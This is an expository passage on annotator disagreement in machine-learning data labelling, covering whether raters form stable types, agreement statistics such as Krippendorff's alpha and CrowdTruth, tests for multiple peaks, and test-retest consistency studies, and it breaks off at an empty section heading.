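# Annotator disagreement: whether raters form stable types, and when to model them instead of averaging their labels

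## What would it mean for raters to be of different types?

In data labelling, people assign categories or scores to material, most often to train or test a machine-learning system. The people are called raters, or annotators, and each thing they judge is an item, such as a news headline to mark as true or false, or a pair of sentences to judge on whether the second follows from the first. Raters often disagree about the same item, so most projects collect several labels for each item and combine them into one, which is called aggregation or pooling. They usually take a majority vote for categories and an average for scores.

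Pooling labels discards the record of who gave which answer. Little is lost if raters disagree only because they make occasional mistakes. But if some groups of raters consistently judge differently from others, the pooled label may only reflect the view of whichever group supplied more people. To tell these cases apart, we need some idea of what a group of raters would look like in the data.

### Why pool at all

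The argument for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and voters err independently, the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With three raters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time; with five, it is right 84% of the time. Averaging works similarly, because independent errors in opposite directions cancel.

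Some judgements need many raters before individual differences cancel out. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of Norwegian grant review, cites earlier work in which the applications accounted for only 17% to 37% of the variance in single reviewers' scores. To raise that share to 75%, a funder would need to average the scores of between 6 and 15 reviewers per application.

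Both arguments assume that there is one right answer and that raters make errors independently. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) notes that such assumptions often fail in practice, and describes an alternative in which every label is a valid judgement and the spread of labels reflects real differences across a population. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in their survey *Beyond Consensus*, add that a majority can outvote the true experts on complex tasks, and can hide minority views. Vote counts don't show which of these situations a project is in, so one has to ask where the disagreement came from.

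### Where a disagreement comes from

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question with a fact-checking task in which raters mark claims as true, false or unverifiable. The first claim is that a recent study proves coffee cures depression. Raters can disagree about it because the item itself allows more than one defensible label. The second is that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and the same rater labels it correctly once and incorrectly the next time because of fatigue or distraction. The third links vitamin D deficiency to bone fractures. One rater answers "true" both times and another answers "false" both times, because they differ in medical expertise.

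Chew and colleagues classify the vitamin D case as a stable tendency of the rater, but it doesn't quite fit that category. Someone without medical knowledge will make mistakes on medical claims and perhaps nowhere else, which is different from answering "false" too readily about everything.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish level noise from pattern noise in *Noise* (2021), their book on variability in professional judgement. Level noise comes from differences in overall strictness, as when some judges give longer sentences than others across the board. Pattern noise comes from judges who would rank the same cases differently. In an interview for Science Friday's *A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2022), Kahneman gave the example of some judges being harder on young defendants than on old ones, while other judges are harder on old ones. Occasion noise is variation within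 one person, who may judge somewhat differently in the morning than in the afternoon. Vasant Dhar, reviewing the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, explains that pattern noise in the broad sense includes both occasion noise and a stable part, which comes from lasting differences in how judges weigh a case.

Put as an equation, the answer that rater *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* is

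$$y_{ijt} = m_j + a_i + p_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

where $m_j$ is the average answer to the item across raters, $a_i$ is the rater's level, $p_{ij}$ is the rater's stable lean on that particular item, and $e_{ijt}$ is whatever the occasion added. The spreads combine as squares. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the book's formula as system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², and splitting the last term gives

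$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{stable pattern noise}^2 + \text{occasion noise}^2$$

When labels are true or false, a rater's level is how often they answer "true". *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures level noise as the standard deviation of the raters' mean labels.

Ambiguity has no term of its own here, and that seems right. An ambiguous item makes room for disagreement; the raters then fill the room, either by leaning the same way every time or by more or less tossing a coin. Chew and colleagues found how much room it makes when they analysed 500 sentence pairs with four raters each. The odds of a label departing from the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. (They identified the ambiguous items from the labels themselves, so the figure is partly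 circular.)

An item's text is limited evidence of why raters disagreed about it. For *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) had a trained linguist judge why crowd workers had disagreed about the offensiveness of 2,574 tweets. The linguist attributed 1,699 of the disagreements to the raters' subjectivity, 503 to ambiguity, 360 to missing information and only 12 to carelessness. But the linguist saw only the tweets, without the raters' histories, and inferred personal bias largely from how divisive the topic was. The count shows that slips were rare in a dataset that had already gone through strict quality control, but only repeated labelling can show whether the same people would have disagreed in the same way a month later.

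Calling a rater's stable lean "noise" also implies that it is unwanted, since Kahneman defined noise in the interview as *unwanted* variability. Whether it is unwanted depends on what the labels are for. Kahneman said he would want variability among his film critics, for example. Chew and colleagues allow for this by giving each rater a personal correct answer, which may differ from the shared one, when the task calls for it.

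### Types, scales and quirks

If every rater labeled every item several times, the occasion noise would average out, leaving stable disagreement. This disagreement can take at least three forms with quite different consequences.

Raters may fall into discrete types. According to De Boeck, Wilson and Acton (2005), in *A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions*, this requires that members of a category be alike and that the categories differ in kind, not just in degree. For raters, that means the same groups disagree with each other on one divisive item after another, and few raters fall in between. Members of a type are nearly interchangeable, so a few labels from a new rater reveal their type, and the other members' labels then predict the rest.

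Raters may instead occupy positions on a continuous scale, such as how much evidence they demand before calling a claim true. If Anna demands more than Ben, and Ben more than Carla, then Ben should accept every claim Anna accepts, and Carla every claim Ben accepts. Different items divide the raters at different points on the scale, so people in the middle agree with the strict end on some items and the lenient end on others. An analyst can still split the raters into "strict" and "lenient" groups, but the boundary will be arbitrary, and people just on either side of it will resemble each other more than they resemble those at the extremes.

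The remaining possibility is that raters have individual quirks: each is consistent, but in a way that nobody else shares. Past agreement between two raters then barely helps predict whether they will agree on the next item, and only a rater's own earlier labels help predict their later ones.

Stable personal leanings are easy to find. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports that people's ratings of how dominant unfamiliar faces looked correlated at 0.62 with their own earlier ratings but at only 0.37 with one another's. For gender the figures were 0.87 and 0.79, so raters shared nearly everything that was stable in their judgements. People differ more over voices. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* attributes between 59% and 75% of the time-stable variance in liking to private taste, depending on the style of singing or speech. In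 calculations of this kind, private taste includes every stable leaning that the raters as a whole don't share, so two camps with opposite tastes would count as private taste just as much as a hundred people with different individual tastes.

Psychology gives some reason to expect that raters differ by degree rather than by type. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) pooled 317 findings from studies that tested whether people differ by kind or by degree. Findings of continuous differences outnumbered findings of types five to one, and no domain favoured types overall. The domains included response styles, which are people's general habits in using a rating scale. Studies that compared their data with simulations of both structures were also much more likely to find a continuum than studies that didn't, which suggests that many of the older types were products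 of the method. Most of this evidence concerns personality and mental disorder, so it provides only a starting expectation for raters.

Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2016) point out in *Kinds versus continua* that the hypotheses of kinds and continua can both be true, and that they are not the only options. Raters could, for instance, form two types and still differ by degree within each.

### Two tables with the same votes

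An invented example shows what pooled labels leave out. Six raters judge ten claims as true (T) or false (F), and they split three to three on every claim. In table A, they divide into the same two groups of three each time.

Table A

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | T | F | T | F | T | F | T | F | T | F |
| Rater 2 | T | F | T | F | T | F | T | F | T | F |
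| Rater 3 | T | F | T | F | T | F | T | F | T | F |
| Rater 4 | F | T | F | T | F | T | F | T | F | T |
| Rater 5 | F | T | F | T | F | T | F | T | F | T |
| Rater 6 | F | T | F | T | F | T | F | T | F | T |
| Votes for T | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

There are exactly ten ways to divide six people into two trios. In table B each of them occurs once.

Table B

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
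|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | T | F | T | F | T | F | T | F | T | F |
| Rater 2 | T | F | F | T | F | F | T | T | F | T |
| Rater 3 | T | T | F | F | T | T | F | T | F | F |
| Rater 4 | F | T | T | F | F | T | T | F | F | T |
| Rater 5 | F | T | F | T | T | F | F | F | T | T |
| Rater 6 | F | F | T | T | F | T | F | T | T | F |
| Votes for T | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

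A majority vote returns ten ties in both cases. The average agreement between pairs of raters is the same too, and has to be: on an evenly split item every rater has two of the other five on the same side, which makes 40% whatever the arrangement. (Agreement coefficients, which build on such averages, inherit the problem.)

The two tables even have the same amount of each kind of noise. In both, every rater says "true" five times out of ten, so level noise is zero. With T counted as 1 and F as 0, the spread around each item's average is 0.5, and all of it is pattern noise. If we assume that all six raters would repeat their answers on another day, all of this pattern noise is stable.

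In table A, six of the fifteen pairs of raters agree on every item and the other nine agree on none. In table B, every pair agrees on exactly four items. Only table A contains types. Rater 1 gives the same answers in both tables, so one person's labels can't show whether that person belongs to a type. That depends on how the labels compare with other raters'. Chew and colleagues look for such relations between raters in real data by adding a term for each pair to their model. If some pairs consistently endorse each other's labels more than their individual habits would predict, the researchers take it as a sign of subcommunities with a shared way of reading.

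Strictness cannot explain table A, because both trios say "true" equally often, but another kind of scale could, such as political leaning. If three raters were on the left and three on the right, and the only claims used were ones that divide people down the middle, the result would be table A, even if the six raters stood at six different points on the scale. Distinguishing this from two real types would require items that split the raters unevenly, one against five or two against four. On a scale, the raters in the minority would come from the ends, whereas with two types they would vary haphazardly within a trio.

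The disagreement in table B could come from raters' individual quirks or from chance. Having the raters label the same items again would show which, because only quirks would lead each rater to give the same answers again. Chance is not a plausible explanation for table A. If raters split at random into two groups of three, the probability that nine further items would all repeat the first split is one in a billion.

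The difference matters when the panel changes. If another person of rater 1's type replaces rater 6 in table A, all ten ties become four-to-two verdicts for that type. If a newcomer with their own quirks replaces a rater in table B, some of the ties break, but a different group of raters forms the majority each time.

The same loss occurs in real datasets, although they are never this clean. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) compares three datasets of emotion labels and finds that similar overall disagreement can come from different behaviour. Some raters apply labels more broadly than others, and some place the boundary between particular emotions differently. Recording each label's share of the votes, instead of only the winning label, still loses all of these rater-specific patterns.

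Summary figures about raters can mislead in the same way. Hesselberg and colleagues analysed data from 134,991 grant reviews and report that stable reviewer tendencies explain only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. That figure could be this low even if reviewers formed types, because they modelled how far each score lay from the average for its application, regardless of direction. In tables A and B, every rater sits exactly half a point from the average on every item, so a study of this design would find no rater effect in either table, whether or not the raters form camps.

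## What do agreement statistics show about a whole dataset and a single item?

Most labelling projects report how well their raters agreed, either as one number for the whole dataset or as one for each item. Tables A and B are a useful test of these statistics. In both tables, the six raters split three to three on every claim, but only table A has the same two groups of raters every time.

### Agreement across a dataset

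The simplest measure of agreement is the share of rater pairs who gave an item the same label. It can be high just because one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two raters check 100 claims and each marks five as false, with no overlap. They agree on 90% of the claims but never agree that a claim is false.

Agreement coefficients therefore compare the raters with chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines one of the most widely used, alpha, as

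$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed within items and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if someone dealt out the same labels to the items at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0. Alpha works for any number of raters, for categories as well as scales, and for datasets in which some raters skipped some items. When the only labels are T and F, the formula becomes

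$$\alpha = 1 - (N-1)\frac{o_{TF}}{N_T N_F}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of labels, of which $N_T$ are T and $N_F$ are F. Each item contributes its number of T votes times its number of F votes, divided by one less than the number of raters, and $o_{TF}$ is the sum of these contributions. For the two raters with 90% agreement, alpha is about −0.05.

In tables A and B, each claim contributes 3 × 3 / 5 = 1.8 to $o_{TF}$, so the ten claims contribute 18. With 60 labels, half of them T, alpha is 1 − 59 × 18 / 900, or about −0.18, in both tables. A negative alpha means that raters disagreed more than chance would predict. It does not show that they form opposing camps, because table B has none. Alpha is negative here because every claim splits evenly, whereas dealing out the same labels at random would make some claims lopsided, and lopsided claims contain more agreeing pairs than even splits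 do.

Researchers often use fixed cut-offs to label such coefficients "moderate" or "substantial". *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), an overview of agreement measures, reports criticism that these cut-offs are too rigid for complex or subjective tasks.

### Agreement on one item or one category

A dataset-wide figure can conceal a few fiercely contested items among many easy ones. Item-level agreement avoids this. The usual measure comes from Joseph Fleiss's version of the kappa coefficient, and is the share of agreeing pairs among the raters of item *j*:

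$$P_j = \frac{\sum_c n_{jc}(n_{jc}-1)}{R(R-1)}$$

where $R$ is the number of raters and $n_{jc}$ is the number who chose label *c*. An even split among six raters gives (6 + 6) / 30 = 0.4, so every claim in both tables scores 0.4. A split of five to one would give 0.67.

Entropy measures how evenly the votes spread over the labels. If $p_{jc}$ is the share of raters who chose label *c*, then

$$H_j = -\sum_c p_{jc}\log_2 p_{jc}$$

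A unanimous item has an entropy of 0, a five-to-one split 0.65 bits, and an even split between two labels 1 bit. All twenty claims in the two tables therefore have an entropy of 1 bit.

Raters may also agree well on one category and badly on another. Agreement specific to category *c* is the probability that, when one rater chooses *c*, another rater of the same item does too:

$$A_c = \frac{\sum_j n_{jc}(n_{jc}-1)}{\sum_j n_{jc}(R-1)}$$

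For the two raters with the 100 claims, agreement calculated separately for each label is 0.95 for "true" and 0 for "false". They never agreed that a claim was false, which the 90% overall agreement doesn't show. In tables A and B, agreement is 0.4 for both labels.

CrowdTruth, a set of measures for crowdsourced labels, also takes account of how reliable each rater seems. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, turn a rater's answer into a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per label, because some tasks let raters choose several labels at once. They compare two answers by the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for answers with nothing in common. The quality score of an item is the weighted average over all pairs of raters *i* and *k*:

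$$Q_j = \frac{\sum_{i \neq k} w_i w_k \cos(v_{ij}, v_{kj})}{\sum_{i \neq k} w_i w_k}$$

The weight $w_i$ depends on how well rater *i* agrees with the others, especially on clear items, and an item's clarity depends on the raters' weights. The calculation therefore starts with every weight at 1 and repeats until the values stop changing. The full formula also weights each label by how consistently raters use it. If raters choose one label each and have equal weights, the score is the same as Fleiss's item-level agreement. Both conditions hold in tables A and B, so every claim again scores 0.4.

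The weights become a problem when one camp is larger than the other. Suppose four raters formed one camp and two the other on every claim. Without weights, each claim would score 0.47. The first update cuts the minority's weights to about a tenth of the majority's, which raises the score to 0.89, and further updates push it towards 1. The method is meant to stop careless raters from making clear items look ambiguous, but in this case it hides the disagreement between the two camps.

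### Comparing pairs of raters

Alpha, item-level agreement, entropy and category-specific agreement depend only on how many votes each label received on each item, so each has the same value for both tables. This is partly by design. In *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters*, Fleiss extended kappa to studies where different people may rate different subjects, so his formula doesn't use raters' identities.

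To find types, one has to follow pairs of raters across items. For raters *i* and *k*, the pairwise agreement over $J$ shared items is

$$g_{ik} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \mathbf{1}[y_{ij} = y_{kj}]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. This is the earlier count of each pair's matching answers, expressed as a share, and it is the only statistic here that distinguishes the tables.

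| Statistic | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Item-level agreement, every claim | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Entropy, every claim | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Agreement specific to "true" or "false" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| CrowdTruth item quality, every claim | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pairwise agreement | 1 within a trio, 0 between trios | 0.4 for every pair |

The pairwise figures need to be kept separate, because their average is again 0.4 in both tables. Dumitrache and colleagues recommend using a rater's average agreement with all other raters to find "communities of thought", but that average is also 0.4 for every rater in both tables.

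Measuring pairwise agreement reliably also takes many shared items. If six raters split at random into two trios on each of ten claims, the agreement rate between pairs would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a pair that agreed on six of the ten would not be unusual.

### One peak or several

When raters use a scale, the shape of an item's ratings also helps show whether the average represents them. The average works reasonably well when ratings gather around one value, but if they form two clusters, it may fall where there are hardly any ratings. True-or-false labels have no such shape because they reduce to a single proportion.

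One way to look for clusters is to describe the ratings as a mixture of normal distributions:

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \mathcal{N}(x; \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

Each component is a bell curve with its own mean and spread, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The analyst fits a single bell curve and a mixture to some of the ratings and checks which gives the remaining ratings a higher probability. This guards against choosing a mixture that only fits chance patterns in the first set. But a mixture of two components can still have one peak. Two equally weighted bell curves with the same standard deviation form two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart, and the second component may just fit a long tail.

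Other tests check directly whether the ratings have more than one peak. Silverman's test replaces each rating with a small bell curve, adds the curves up, and widens them until only one peak remains. It then draws new samples from the resulting curve. If few of them need as much widening as the real ratings did, the test rejects the hypothesis of a single peak. The dip test, as *critband* (2026) describes it, uses the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the ratings and the closest one-peaked distribution. *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* (Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal, 2016) compared such tests and found that Silverman's test and the dip test with its standard calibration are usually very conservative. Both therefore often miss a real second peak.

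*Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) uses a measure called normalised distance from unimodality for scales with a few steps. It is based on the largest rise in the share of raters from one step to the next, moving away from the most popular rating in either direction. Dividing this rise by the share who chose the most popular rating gives a number from 0 to 1. If 40% of raters choose 1, 30% choose 5 and 10% choose each rating in between, the largest rise is 20 points, from 4 to 5, and the measure is 20/40, or 0.5.

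### Reproducible disagreement about inferences

Mixtures of this kind are the basis for a widely repeated claim about natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) collected 50 ratings for each of 500 sentence pairs, 100 from each of five datasets. Raters moved a slider from "definitely not true" through a neutral middle to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They rescaled each rater's scores so that differences in how raters used the slider would not count as disagreement.

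For each pair of sentences, they set ten ratings aside and fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of bell curves to the rest. For most pairs the two models did equally well, which suggests a single consensus. When one did better, it was nearly always the mixture that better predicted the ten ratings set aside. In 20% of the pairs, the mixture had a second curve with a weight above 0.2. In one of these pairs, raters disagreed over whether "swatting" something necessarily means hitting it forcefully.

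Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether missing context explained the split, since raters could have imagined different situations. They showed raters new material as single words, as sentences or within a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could also raise the variance. But tiredness should not produce separate clusters, and the advantage of the mixture over the single bell curve roughly doubled, from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs.

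In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) present *ChaosNLI*, a dataset with more raters per item but simpler labels. It contains 464,500 labels, 100 for each of 4,645 items. About two thirds of the items come from two standard inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and the researchers chose ones on which only three of the five original raters had backed the majority label. The other 1,532 items come from a task in which raters choose the likelier of two explanations.

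The new majority differed from the old label for 25% of the SNLI items, 32% of the MNLI items and 11% of the explanation items. The first two figures are high because of how Nie and colleagues chose the items; the changes amount to only about 4% and 5% of the full SNLI and MNLI development sets. Adding raters settled some disagreements but not others. Three of the five original raters thought that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones said this did not follow. The new raters split 50 to 50 between "follows" and "neither" on whether a person gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

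With 100 labels, the standard error of the share of raters choosing a given label is at most five percentage points, so chance can't explain an even split if nearly all raters in the wider pool would agree. Carelessness is also unlikely to explain the split, because raters had to pass a test and the researchers blocked those who did badly on items with near-unanimous answers.

Both studies give good evidence that another sample of raters would disagree in similar proportions. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, go further and cite Pavlick and Kwiatkowski as having shown reproducible patterns grounded in legitimate differences of interpretation. But reproducing a split doesn't establish its cause, and Jayaweera and Dorr note that no established method separates ambiguity in the text from unclear guidelines or rater behaviour.

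### Studies in which most items had one peak

Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, repeated the mixture analysis with ratings of how similar two Chinese sentences are in meaning. Four trained raters scored nearly 15,000 pairs from 0 to 5, and another 15 scored the 6,051 pairs on which the first four had disagreed most. A mixture fit better than a single bell curve on 83% of the 2,000 test pairs, but 88.6% of these pairs had only one component with non-negligible weight, and 11.3% had two. Most of the improvement in fit presumably came from tails and outliers. Since these were the most contentious pairs in the dataset, two clusters are probably even rarer among the others.

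The strongest contrast comes from *ProbCOPA*, the dataset introduced in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026). Its 210 items are everyday inferences that are likely or unlikely but never certain, such as inferring worse traffic than usual from an accident on the highway. Between 25 and 30 people rated each item from 0 to 100. Silverman's test did not reject the hypothesis of a single peak in the ratings for any item. When 30 new people rated 30 of the items, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original ones, and another round with slightly different wording gave 0.97. The full distributions also did not differ significantly. So people can disagree reproducibly without forming separate clusters.

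Kamath and colleagues suggest that sharp divisions may not arise with the right material, which is plausible, but their test is weak evidence for it. If the test wrongly rejected 5% of one-peaked items, as its threshold nominally allows, it would have rejected about ten of the 210 items even if all of them had one peak. It rejected none, which is consistent with its reputation for caution. With fewer than 30 ratings per item, it could easily have missed a small second peak.

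The scales differed too. In Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study, the middle of the slider meant that the first sentence left the matter open, whereas in *ProbCOPA* it meant medium likelihood. Kamath and colleagues observe that the earlier ratings cluster at the two ends and the middle, with hardly any in between. If raters treated the slider as a choice among three answers, their ratings would form two peaks on any item that fell between two of those answers, even if their opinions differed only slightly.

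### Who stands behind each peak

Even two clear peaks in an item's ratings would not show that raters come in types. Suppose the raters in tables A and B had used a slider, giving a rating near 90 for every T and near 10 for every F. Every claim in both tables would then have two peaks of three raters each, but only in table A would the same three people always share a peak.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held some ratings back, but this doesn't show whether individual raters consistently favor one reading. The ten held-back ratings came from different people than the ratings used to fit the mixture, and the mixture would have predicted them just as well if every rater had tossed a coin between two readings. The test checks only whether the mixture reproduces the proportion of raters at each peak, not whether it predicts particular people's answers.

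Searching each item for a group of raters who agree with each other doesn't help either. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos did this for comments rated for toxicity or hate speech, looking for any subset of at least three raters whose ratings had a single peak. In two datasets with about five raters per comment, some comments had no such subset. In two others, with at least 70 raters, every comment had one. The second result was inevitable, because when 70 people choose from a handful of options, at least three must give the same rating, and identical ratings have a single peak. A group found this way on one item is evidence of a rater type only if its members also agree with each other on other items.

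Pooling items can hide a real group. In a simulation by Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, men and women disagree about which of two comments is toxic. On each comment, the ratings within each gender have one peak. When the two comments are combined, each gender's ratings have two peaks and the difference between the genders disappears. Pooling would also hide the difference between the two trios in table A, because they say "true" equally often.

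Rater types can also exist when the ratings for every item have a single peak. If one group rated an item at 50 on average and an equally large group rated it at 70, each with a standard deviation of 15, the combined ratings would have a single peak at 60. The same two groups could differ by 20 points on every item without a test for multiple peaks detecting them. The evidence from *ProbCOPA* therefore counts against sharp divisions on single items, but not against stable differences between raters.

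Detecting such differences requires the same people to have rated many of the same items. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters judged about 50 of the 500 sentence pairs on average, so two typical raters would share about five if pairs were assigned at random. Likewise, two people who each rated 30 of the *ProbCOPA* items would share about four. Wang and colleagues' data suit this purpose much better because the same 19 people rated all 6,051 contentious pairs, but their mixture analysis treated each sentence pair separately.

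## Do raters give the same answer when asked again?

Even when everyone on a panel has rated the same items, each person has usually rated each item only once. A split that recurs on many items, like the one in table A, is too regular to be chance, but it doesn't show that the groups last. Three of the six raters might have misread the instructions that day and swapped the two labels, and the groups would then disappear once someone explained the task again. Groups count as types only if they persist from one occasion to the next, which can be checked by giving the same people the same items again. The share of items on which a rater then repeats their earlier label is their within-rater agreement. Low agreement also limits how useful types could be, because if raters often contradict themselves, knowing their type can't make their next label very predictable.

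Researchers seldom check whether raters give the same answer when asked again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported within-rater agreement, over half of them on machine translation. Most of the papers that gave the interval between ratings had repeated the items in the same session, when raters may still remember their answers. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people from annotation teams. They conclude that projects commonly judge quality only by agreement between raters.

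### Sixteen raters, two weeks apart

Abercrombie and colleagues also ran an experiment with four tasks. Raters judged whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), and whether an expression such as "it" referred to anything (anaphora). For each task, the researchers picked 50 items on which the original raters had disagreed strongly. Of the 30 new raters who started, 16 completed both rounds, which were two weeks apart.

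These 16 raters repeated their own label from two weeks earlier 74.2% of the time, only a little more often than two different raters agreed (66.7%). Every rater's self-agreement was between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless people can't explain the low average. The standard deviation across raters was 4.3 percentage points, compared with about three expected from chance alone with 200 items each. Both kinds of agreement would presumably be higher on less contested items.

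The researchers propose interpreting the two kinds of agreement together. They sort items into four cells, shown here with the share of the 200 items in each.

| | Raters disagree with each other | Raters agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters repeat their own labels** | Differing perspectives (14.5%) | Straightforward item (40%) |
| **Raters change their own labels** | Ambiguity, difficulty or poor work (36.5%) | Systematic errors or changed values (9%) |

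The share of differing perspectives was 20% for entailment, 18% for offence, and 10% each for sentiment and anaphora. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected it to be higher in the social tasks (offence and sentiment) than in the linguistic ones (entailment and anaphora), but the results don't follow that pattern.

To validate the scheme, two postdoctoral researchers in language processing labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels were not significantly related to the two kinds of agreement (p = 0.26). This result is hard to interpret because the experts agreed only weakly with each other. Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement between two raters, was 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offence, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. The items' positions in the scheme were also uncertain. With 16 raters, an item's within-rater agreement has a standard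 error of about 11 percentage points, and the standard deviation across items was only 16 points, so many items may have been placed in their cell by chance.

### How much of the disagreement is stable?

Sorting items into high and low also ignores how far apart the two kinds of agreement are, and this gap has an exact meaning. Suppose that rater *i* gives an item the label *c* with probability $p_{ic}$ each time, regardless of earlier answers. The chance that the rater gives two different labels on two occasions is $1-\sum_c p_{ic}^2$. The chance that raters *i* and *k* disagree is $1-\sum_c p_{ic}p_{kc}$. Averaging the first quantity over all $R$ raters gives $D_{\text{self}}$, and averaging the second over all pairs of different raters gives $D_{\text{between}}$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

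$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{self}} = \sum_c \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_i (p_{ic}-\bar p_c)^2$$

where $\bar p_c$ is the raters' average probability of choosing *c*. The right-hand side is the variance of the raters' answer probabilities, summed over the labels.

For example, if one rater says "true" with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, each contradicts themselves 18% of the time, and they disagree with each other 82% of the time. The gap is 0.64, and the variance is 0.32 for each answer. If both raters answered by tossing a coin, they would disagree with each other as often as with themselves, and the gap would be zero.

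Dividing the gap by $D_{\text{between}}$ gives the stable share of the disagreement. With two labels, this is the fraction of squared system noise that comes from level noise and stable pattern noise together. Abercrombie and colleagues don't report this share, but it follows from their percentages. For entailment, it is (72.6 − 58.6) / (100 − 58.6), or 34%.

| Task | Between-rater agreement | Within-rater agreement | Stable share (own calculation) |
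|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Offence | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |

Most of the disagreement on these contested items, then, was of a kind that also appeared when the same rater answered twice. The exact shares are uncertain because each gap has a standard error of roughly three to four percentage points, judging by the published spreads across items. The differences between the last three tasks therefore mean little, and even entailment's lead could be due to chance.

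Cohen's kappa provides a rough check on the shares above because it makes nearly the same comparison. For a single item, it compares how often the 16 raters repeated their label with how often the labels would match if someone shuffled the second-round labels among them. The average kappas in the paper are 0.28 for entailment, 0.27 for offence, 0.22 for anaphora and 0.17 for sentiment, in the same order as the shares.

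Rater types could explain at most the part of disagreement that persists when raters are asked again, and possibly none of it, because that part also includes differences in leniency, positions on a continuous scale and individual quirks.

### What could distort the stable share

The calculation assumes that raters don't remember their earlier answers, that their leanings stay the same between rounds, and that occasions are independent. Small violations matter because a change of one percentage point in within-rater agreement shifts the share by two to four points.

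Memory makes the share too high. If raters had remembered and repeated one answer in ten and judged the rest afresh, the true share would be 26% for entailment and 6% for sentiment. Drift makes it too low, because a rater who has changed their mind looks the same as one who was never sure. Abercrombie and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which consistency fell as the interval grew, from minutes to days in one and from a week to a month in the other. Fading memory and drift would both produce this pattern, so we can't tell from it which interval is right.

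If something affects all raters on one occasion, such as recent news, they agree with each other more than they otherwise would, which lowers the share. The share rises when a rater's circumstances repeat, for example when they see the items in the same order both times.

Choosing items because the same raters disagreed about them earlier also distorts retest results. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three raters scored 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of them rescored 250 texts, including 220 chosen because one rater's score had been more than 50 points away from the average of the other two. The two raters' new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but at only 0.579 and 0.419 with their own earlier scores. If each rater's leanings had stayed constant and the two scoring occasions had been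 independent, the correlation between the two raters could not have exceeded about 0.49.

Selection explains part of this, because it favoured texts for which a rater's first score was unusual even for that rater. (Abercrombie and colleagues avoided the problem by recruiting new raters.) But selection can't easily explain why a fourth rater's scores for the same texts correlated at only 0.42 and 0.40 with the new scores. Across the full dataset, this person had agreed with the two raters about as well as they agreed with each other. The two seem to have moved in the same direction in the second round. One of them suspected that after several subjective texts in a row, they had begun looking for signs of objectivity and given the next texts lower scores.

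### Removing noise from the vote shares

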